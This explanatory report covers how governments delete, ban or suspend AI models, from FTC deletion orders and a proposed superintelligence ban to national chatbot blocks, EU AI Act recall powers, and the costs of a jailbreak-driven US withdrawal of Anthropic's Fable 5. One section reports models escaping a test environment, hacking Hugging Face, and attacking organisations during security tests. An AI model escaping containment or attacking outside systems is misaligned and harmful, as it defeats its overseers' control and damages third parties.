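### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and made companies destroy models built on data they had no right to use. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a fraudster give up the profits. In 2021 the FTC finalised an order against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about face recognition. It required Everalbum to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had built from users' pictures, along with some of the pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly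 Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

The FTC's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 is closer to a withdrawal. The chain had used face recognition in its stores for years, and the system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years, to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and to tell outside companies that held them to delete them too.

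Unlike a training ban, a deletion order stops a model already in use, because a service can't run the model without its weights. But all three companies settled, so these cases don't show how a court would treat a company that contested an order. Their models were also small and served narrow purposes. If 1% of the text used to train a large language model came from an unlawful source, nobody could cut that 1% out of the weights. The regulator would have to choose between destroying a product that millions of people use and accepting an imperfect remedy such as unlearning. A company that won an appeal after deleting its model would have to train it again from the start, unless the court had let it keep a sealed copy.

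FTC deletion orders also depend on how the company built the model. Nobody accused Anthropic of building Fable 5 unlawfully, so a jailbreak would not have justified one.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines a ban, a pause and a licence. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined this as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill as introduced narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions would also ban AI capable of disempowering humanity.

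The pause would begin immediately for systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

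During the pause, the House version would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or deploying one not yet on the market, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A model already on the market could apparently stay there. If someone found a jailbreak in it, the ban on modification might prevent a fix. Anthropic fixed Fable 5 by training a separate, smaller classifier, and whether that counted as modifying the covered system would depend on how the department read the law.

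Another part of the bill could reach models already in service. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. On that reading, the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models. However, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

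Both can be right, since a small chatbot might have none of the traits while a frontier model has several. Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its argument rests on the bill's wording and the sponsors' own description of current models. The word "possess" matters most for withdrawal, because a company that may not possess a model would have to destroy it. Fable 5 could come back in July only because Anthropic had kept its weights. According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order dangerous systems modified, disconnected from the internet or made inoperative, so the bill includes a shutdown power as well as a ban on future development.

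The Senate bill, S. 5493, is still in the Commerce Committee, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, is still in the Oversight Committee. Both will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts first. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the proposal little chance from the start. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with AI that improves itself, and said it might attract some Republicans.

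### One jailbreak under each power

Suppose somebody finds a serious jailbreak in a hosted model three days after release, and the provider is slow to respond. The table starts on the day the government learns of the jailbreak. It assumes that each power already exists in law and that officials use each power on its own.

| Power | Day one | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The model keeps running while the regulator asks for documents | Still running; the provider may have fixed it to avoid a larger fine | Perhaps a decision, then an appeal; payment comes later, if at all |
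| Approval with power to suspend, as in China | The regulator can demand a fix or suspend the service | Back after a fix, or still off | The provider's next model probably gets a harder review |
| Voluntary review, as in the US order of 2 June | Nothing, because the review period is over | Officials may have asked for further tests | Testers look for the same weakness in the next model |
| Training restriction | The model keeps running | Still running, perhaps with fewer ways to repair it | Still running, but out of date; its successor is late |
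| Deletion order | The model keeps running while the regulator investigates how the company built it | Usually the same | Gone for good if the regulator proves its case; otherwise no change |
| Access suspension | The listed users lose access within hours or days; attackers outside that group keep it | Those users may be back after a fix | Over, or a permanent exclusion |
| Remote disablement | Everyone loses access within hours | Probably back, as Fable 5 was after nearly nineteen days | Back, or replaced by a newer model |

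The first month matters most, because engineers can often repair a hosted model in that time, as they did with Fable 5. A fine or a training restriction has no direct effect during that month, though a fine can encourage a quick repair if the provider expects the regulator to be more lenient in return. After a year, the provider has probably fixed the flaw or retired the model, and the fine mainly affects how the company and its competitors test their next models.

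### Speed and the right to be heard

The slower tools make mistakes easier to correct. The Garante was wrong about its own authority, but OpenAI lost only the cost of the guarantee and the lawsuit because the court suspended the fine while it considered the case. Anthropic and its customers had no such protection in June. Lutnick could restore customers' access to Fable 5, but he could not undo the nineteen days they went without it. Eight other models turned out to be able to write the exploit that alarmed officials, and a hearing of even a few days might have revealed this before the shutdown.

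Formal procedures also make regulators justify their decisions and choose a measure that fits the problem. The Luxembourg court sent Amazon's fine back because the regulator had not done this properly. Other providers can learn what the law expects of them from a published decision, but not from a private letter to one company. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at Kessler's hearing that the administration increasingly acts through such letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler told a Republican critic at the same hearing that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

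The counterargument is that harm continues in the meantime. A hacker who learns of a jailbreak can use it the same evening and post it for others, and a fine two years later doesn't help a hospital whose systems the hacker broke into. Clearview had a legal duty to delete Europeans' data and went on using it. Long procedures also suit rich companies, which can pay for an appeal on ten grounds while their product stays on sale. A regulator that gives notice by publishing its concerns in detail may also show attackers where to look.

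How much this matters depends on how bad the possible harm is and whether somebody is already causing it. If Amazon's report was the government's only evidence, giving Anthropic a few days' notice would have done little harm. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China was already using the bypass. Good evidence of that would have made waiting harder to defend, but officials have not published any.

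A regulator can also act quickly through a court. When Ireland's regulator wanted to stop X from training on Europeans' posts, it made an urgent application to a judge instead of issuing a fine. Within weeks, X agreed to stop, though it could have contested the application in court.

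## What happened when other governments suspended AI services?

The Irish regulator's case against X concerned only training, and Grok remained available throughout. Other authorities have suspended AI services that people were already using. Italy did so early enough and for long enough that economists could measure the harm.

| Case | Authority and legal ground | Length | Terms of return | What stopped |
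|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority (the Garante), under the GDPR | 31 March to 28 April | Privacy notices, rights to object, an age check | Access from Italy |
| Cruise robotaxis, California, 2023 | Department of Motor Vehicles, under state rules on self-driving cars | From 24 October; never lifted | Proof that the cars were safe | All driverless trips, soon across the US |
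| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | The Garante, under the GDPR | From 30 January, with no end date | None set | Mainly app downloads |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Personal Information Protection Commission, under the privacy act | 15 February to 28 April | Compliance with Korean privacy law | New app downloads only |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Communications ministry, under a 2020 regulation on online platforms | 10 January to 1 February | Written commitments from X, with further checks | Access through Indonesian networks |
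| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications regulator, under a 1998 communications law | 11 to 23 January | Extra safeguards | Access through Malaysian networks |

The table leaves out bans on officials' devices, such as those Australia and Taiwan imposed on DeepSeek, because the public could still use the service.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, ten days after the data breach at OpenAI, Pasquale Stanzione, chair of Italy's Garante, signed an urgent order against the company. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a privacy regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data while it investigates. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the grounds: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about real people and did not check whether users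 were over 13.

Stanzione ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so the order amounted to a ban. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023), and OpenAI blocked Italian IP addresses on 31 March. The order applied to people by location, not nationality, so OpenAI could comply by blocking one country. Anthropic had no such easy way to comply with Lutnick's letter of June 2026. But the block did not cover everything in Stanzione's order. Someone in France could still ask ChatGPT about a named person in Italy, and OpenAI would then be processing that person's data. The Garante's later conditions don't cover this.

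Stanzione acted alone, under an emergency procedure. His order would lapse unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023), and the board confirmed it on 8 April. By then OpenAI's managers had met the board by video and sent two letters. On 11 April the regulator issued nine demands (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, including explaining how it used personal data in training, letting people object, offering to correct or erase false statements, and asking returning users their age. It had until the end of May to submit a plan for verifying users' ages.

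ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had added an online form for opting out of training, a new privacy policy and a "welcome back" page for Italian users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI also gave some of the new information to people outside Europe. The changes concerned notices and rights, and none of the Garante's nine demands required OpenAI to retrain the model. The Garante continued its investigation and later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court annulled the fine. The four-week suspension therefore changed OpenAI's conduct more than the fine did.

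The Garante had used the same power in February 2023 against Replika, an American companion chatbot, because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

### What the ban cost

The most quoted estimate, that Italian programmers' output halved, comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, which Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) finished while the ban was still in force. They studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Using a difference-in-differences design, they compared the change in Italian users' activity after the ban began with the change among Austrian and French users over the same days, so that anything affecting all three countries equally would cancel out.

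The daily chance that a user would publish a release, meaning a finished version of a program that others can install, halved from only about 2.4%. The fall lasted two working days and appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. Overall, it found no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output. On an average day about 23% of users did some productive work on the site, and the margin of error around the estimated effect runs from a fall of roughly 4% in that figure to a rise of roughly 9%. Users did close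 fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests for changes). The less experienced half, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. ChatGPT's mistakes may have been wasting more of beginners' time than its help saved, or it may have been distracting them, but the data can't separate these explanations.

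Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over four months and reached a different conclusion. They compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT cut Italians' code-related activity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, reviews, discussions and similar exchanges rose by 9.6%. In this study, beginners lost the most productivity. Bonabi and colleagues think the earlier study's window was too short, because software takes weeks to move from design through testing. That is plausible, and the shorter study also fell in the run-up to Easter. But the two teams also used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a user did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues combined new projects,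 code changes and proposed changes into one measure. Neither team measured the quality of the software.

Many Italians looked for a way round the ChatGPT block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Google's index of searches for VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, was about 52 points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged about 21 points above it over the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9%. These figures don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT. Many employers forbid such tools, so the workers whose output matters most here may have been the least able to use them.

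*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared investors' reactions to 228 listed Italian companies and 228 others in the EU and Britain of similar size, profitability and industry. During Italy's ban, shares of Italian companies in information and professional services, the sectors most exposed to generative AI, did about 9% worse than the comparison would predict. Smaller and younger companies also did worse. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly when the ban began or ended.

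A 9% loss is hard to explain by the work lost during four weeks without a chatbot alone. Investors may have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI, which would fit the exposed shares' failure to recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Unrelated trouble in those companies could also explain the loss, although the researchers ran several checks against this. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), doesn't mention the 9% and concentrates on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts based in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and their forecasts became less accurate. This comparison is more convincing because both groups followed the same firms and only one had lost ChatGPT.

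These results are a poor guide to the effects of a ban now. ChatGPT was four months old in March 2023, and most users accessed it in a browser. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available to Italian programmers. Since then, companies have built hosted models into products and agents that stop working when the model does, so a similar ban would probably do more damage, although customers now have many more rival models to switch to. Economists also can't easily repeat the analysis for June 2026, because Fable 5 disappeared everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected countries such as France or Spain for comparison, and customers had used it for only three days.

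### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to EU privacy law. The regulator called the answer "entirely unsatisfactory" in Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). It ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect and no end date.

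The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, lists the breaches officials found. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of data, the company stored the data in China, and it had no representative in the EU. The order also records that the app was gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. DeepSeek had offered to do little beyond removing the app. The Garante could threaten fines and criminal penalties, but it had no more leverage over a company in Hangzhou than over Clearview AI.

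Italians could also get the model from other companies. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, and by the end of January both Microsoft and Amazon offered it on their clouds, so an Italian firm could use R1 without sending any data to DeepSeek. This need not concern a privacy regulator who objected to how DeepSeek handled data, but it would defeat an order meant to keep people from using a model because of what it could do.

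DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's privacy commission, halting new downloads of its app there at 6 pm on Saturday 15 February. The commission described the halt as voluntary and said the company had admitted not fully considering Korean law, according to The Korea Times' *China's AI model downloads temporarily blocked in South Korea over privacy concerns* (2025). The website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025), and the commission advised existing app users not to enter personal information.

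In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud firm, until 10 April, according to a Reuters report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek published a privacy policy in Korean. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had accepted only some of the commission's recommendations.

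A regulator can also put pressure on the app stores. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Around the new year of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, to produce sexualised images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January. Malaysia's regulator, which had already sent X and xAI two notices, blocked it the next day. The regulator complained that the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines also blocked Grok briefly that month.

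These governments had domestic internet companies block the service, so they did not depend on xAI to do it. Users could get round the blocks with a VPN or a changed network setting, and reporters found Grok still answering users through X. A national block is also poorly suited to preventing this kind of harm. It might stop an Indonesian from making a fake image of a neighbour, but a user in another country could still make one and post it where Indonesians would see it.

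X announced on 14 January that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises. The blocks may have hurried the change, but British, European and Californian authorities were pressing X at the same time, so it is unclear how much the blocks contributed. Italy closed a service for a similar reason in October 2025, when the Garante ordered Clothoff, an app for making fake nude pictures, to stop processing Italians' data.

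### Cruise in California

The other suspensions concerned software on remote servers, whereas Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, with immediate effect and no end date. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said officials did not see the part of the video that showed the dragging when they first met the company. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A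 law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to show all of it, that a poor internet connection had interfered, and that nobody had told the officials about the dragging.

The DMV's suspension of Cruise's driverless cars was more precisely targeted than any of the chatbot bans. It stopped the dangerous use but let Cruise keep testing cars with a human safety driver, so the company could still improve its software. It was also simple to enforce, because a car without a driver is easy to spot on a public street, while users can reach a banned chatbot through a VPN.

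California could suspend Cruise's driverless cars only within the state, but Cruise halted them nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change the software that had caused the dragging. California never restored the driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The pedestrian's injuries were the immediate cause, but Cruise's lack of candour probably did as much to destroy the regulators' trust. A company that wants a suspension lifted needs officials to believe what it tells them, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

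### What the European Commission may ask for

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models against any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based (TNW, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can restrict or recall a model at the end of a longer process.

The Commission normally starts by asking the provider for documents and information under Article 91. Its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request. A provider that refuses to answer the request can be fined. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert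 from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through an API or to its source code.

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to take steps to reduce a risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The Act sets no specific test for the third and most drastic request, but the Commission must respect the EU principle of proportionality and would find it hard to justify a recall without an evaluation.

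Providers have two main protections. First, the AI Office may hold another structured dialogue before the Commission makes a request, and if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Second, Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in EU product law, including at least ten working days to respond before a decision, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes in June. In an emergency, officials can decide first but must then hear the provider as soon as possible. Engineers had already done much of the repair work on Fable 5 within two weeks, which is the length of the ten-working-day period.

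The Commission may have difficulty reaching the point of using Article 93. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported in September that the AI Office had begun enforcement with a team of 36. The office had earlier struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it was unclear what would happen if it found a serious problem. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), the Commission has since been enlarging its enforcement team and has opened confidential channels for employees and users to report violations.

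### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the model platform Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic said that Claude models had attacked three organisations during security tests. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, from the French site KultureGeek, reports that a mistake by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had given Claude real internet access in what should have been a simulation. TNW quoted Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, as complaining about the Hugging Face case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

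The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

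The companies' best defence is probably the research exemption in Article 2 of the Act, which covers research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that this includes a model that escapes during testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

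The official's argument has some weak points. Article 2 depends on whether the provider has put the model on the market, and breaking into another company's servers does not put a model on the market. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as planned testing of a system for its intended purpose, which fits an accidental escape poorly. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from their development as well as their use. On this view, the breach is a failure of risk assessment by a company that already sells such models in Europe. The exemption would also not apply to any model already on sale when the test took place.

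The timing could cause a further argument, because providers' duties began to apply in August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them until after the companies had disclosed these incidents. Officials may therefore concentrate on what the companies have done since. Even if they prove a breach, the likely result is a fine.

### Blocking at the border and stopping at the source

None of the governments that suspended a chatbot could switch off the model. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT took effect because OpenAI agreed to block users there, and the model remained available elsewhere. DeepSeek disputed Italy's authority and left its website open. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot without the company's cooperation, but users could get around the blocks.

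The provider's home state can do much more, at least with a hosted model, because it has power over the company's managers and assets. In June the United States used that power to end access to Fable 5 in Italy, Indonesia and everywhere else, and none of those governments had any say. China has similar power over DeepSeek's own service. If a foreign hacker used a hosted model to attack an Italian hospital, Italy would have to persuade the provider or its home government to act.

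The EU is between a home government and a foreign one. A recall under Article 93 would apply only to the European market, and a provider could comply by blocking European users, as OpenAI once blocked users in Italy. But few companies want to lose that market, and the Commission can fine them on their worldwide turnover, so it has a good chance of getting changes that reach users elsewhere. Some providers are also based in Europe, such as Mistral, whose staff and servers French and EU authorities can reach. For Mistral's hosted models, the US would be the foreign government.

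## What must providers and customers plan for?

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among the users who lost Anthropic's two strongest models in June. Anthropic could not restore them itself, so EU officials held talks with the White House, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported. Ordinary customers had no contacts in Washington, so how well they coped depended mostly on what they had arranged beforehand.

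### What the outage cost customers

Notion, which makes workplace software, turned Fable 5 off in its product within hours. It told users that their personal agents could no longer use the model and that custom agents would run on Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to a status notice copied in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). The incident lasted 18 days and 19 hours, and the page lists it as "minor". Cosmic, a content-management company, moved every agent and workflow that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. When Fable 5 returned, those agents stayed on Opus 4.8 until customers changed the setting by hand.

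The order did these firms little harm, partly because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and hardly anyone could have built a product that needed it. An order six months later would have harmed customers who had tuned their software to the model and promised their own clients results that an older model might not match.

People who had already adopted the models noticed the difference at once. Robert Davitt, a product lead at the software company Fin, described feeling "quasi-lobotomized" without Mythos (McCann, 2026, *Why the US Restricted Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*). He had a couple of urgent tasks that the model would have finished before lunch. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, alleged much greater harm, arguing that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact" (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*), but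 no court tested that claim.

Security teams complained loudest. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) noted that Anthropic had been about to offer its strongest security models to more businesses. PYMNTS reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that opposed the controls and asked officials to commit to a new process for assessing AI risk. By 16 June it had nearly 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Some feared that American companies would stop building tools that help defenders find and fix flaws. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

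That was an overstatement, since Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained in use for such research throughout. But the fear had some basis. To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks more harmless debugging requests than before, so defenders regained a slightly less useful model.

### What it cost Anthropic

The order had little visible effect on Anthropic's revenue. The company took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its revenue in the quarter ending 30 June was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Almost the whole outage fell in that quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous three months. Together, these figures imply that revenue more than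 doubled, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

The order might have reduced Anthropic's revenue, which averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable 5 would have supplied a tenth of that, eighteen days without it cost at most $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The loss was probably smaller, because many customers paid for Opus 4.8 instead, at half the price per word of output. Mowshowitz blames the slower third quarter on Anthropic's data-retention rule, unpopular Opus models, OpenAI's competing model Astra and possibly the season, and does not mention the June order.

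FutureSearch also expected little lasting damage. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) predicted annualised revenue of $93 billion for May 2027 both before and after the ban, because Anthropic's fast-growing coding product ran on models the order did not cover. The ban mainly made bad outcomes more likely. FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list on the stock market before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and lowered its pessimistic valuation from $750 billion to $627 billion. It reversed most of the valuation cut once Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November.

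In its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before listing, Anthropic cited the June order as an example of government action that could hurt its business and could happen again. The warning of "material revenue losses" quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) concerns President Trump's February ban on federal use and the Pentagon's supply-chain label. For measures like the June order, Anthropic stressed harm to its reputation. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so its main risk is that commercial customers will start to doubt that its models will stay available.

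### What the contract gives a customer

Contracts usually give customers little basis for claiming compensation after a withdrawal. Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 let it suspend a service when the law prohibited providing it. Anthropic promised reasonable efforts to give written notice and to resume service once the cause had gone, and it excluded liability for losses during the suspension. Amazon's customer agreement, which covers firms that buy Claude through its cloud, was similar. Amazon ordinarily gave 12 months' notice before dropping an important feature, but not when it had to act sooner to comply with the law. Its force majeure clause, which excuses failures caused by events beyond its control, expressly covered government orders. Large customers often negotiate their own terms.

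American law would often excuse the provider even without such clauses. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, excuses a seller who cannot deliver because it complied in good faith with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. General contract law has a similar rule. An American customer could still object that Lutnick barred only foreigners, and that Anthropic cut off Americans because it could not tell the two apart. Anthropic would reply that it had to comply the same evening. The exclusion of liability would probably defeat the customer's claim anyway.

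The excuse may become harder to use without an explicit clause, because it traditionally depends on an event that both sides assumed would not happen. Anthropic now tells investors that a government-ordered withdrawal might happen again.

Refunds matter little to a business that pays for each request, because it owes nothing while a model is off, although its own product may be losing money. Subscribers, however, keep paying. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic included it in most paid plans for one week, and after 7 July it charged subscribers extra for it through usage credits. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked users for "bearing with us" but offered no refund. Consumers in the EU may have a better claim, since EU law entitles them to a price reduction when a digital service falls short of what the contract promised. A court would have to decide whether the contract promised that particular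 model or only access to Claude.

Anthropic has warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead buyers to demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The most useful protection against a withdrawal is a clause that reduces any minimum spending commitment if a named model is unavailable for more than, say, ten days. A customer could also ask for notice within an hour of an order, and for guaranteed capacity on the provider's next-best model, because other customers will be moving to it at the same time.

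A firm that builds a product on someone else's model needs to compare its contract with the provider to its contracts with clients. If the provider owes it nothing during a suspension but the firm has promised clients 99.9% availability, the firm bears the whole loss. It can exclude government orders from that promise, or reserve the right to substitute another model without asking each client first.

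### What banks must already do

Financial regulators already require much of this planning. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, and its definition of technology services is broad enough to include a hosted model. Before a bank contracts for a service that supports a critical function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier elsewhere. It must also have a tested exit plan that identifies alternatives, so that it can leave the supplier without interrupting its business.

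DORA's exit rules suit a planned departure better than a withdrawal order. They require the contract to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves away. On 12 June customers had a few hours at most, and no contract could have obliged Anthropic to keep serving foreign users against the Commerce Department's order.

Customers can also depend on a model indirectly. A bank may buy a fraud-detection tool from a software firm that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud. DORA requires the bank to keep a register of its technology contracts, including important subcontractors, which should show this dependence. In November 2025 EU supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector and placed them under direct oversight. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

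British regulators require banks to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the longest disruption it could allow before customers or markets suffered intolerable harm. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within that limit. In 2023, American regulators jointly advised banks to plan for moving a supplier's work elsewhere or in-house, but this guidance is not binding.

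A bank with a substitute model available may still not be allowed to use it immediately. Greenberg Traurig warned that internal policies, promises to clients, limits on handling data and validation procedures might all require a review before a company switches models. If a bank starts this review only after a withdrawal order, it could be unable to use the substitute until the review is finished.

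### A plan for a firm that runs on one model

A hypothetical firm sells claims-handling software to insurers and runs everything on Fable 5. The software answers policyholders in a live chat, reads about 2,000 new claims a day and drafts monthly reports. It also includes an agent that updates insurers' records and pays small claims.

The firm should first decide how long it could go without each task. The chat can be down for perhaps fifteen minutes before people start calling the insurer. Claims can wait a day, the agent can stop for two days if it stops cleanly, and the reports can wait two weeks. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly nineteen days, so the firm would have needed another way to produce even the reports.

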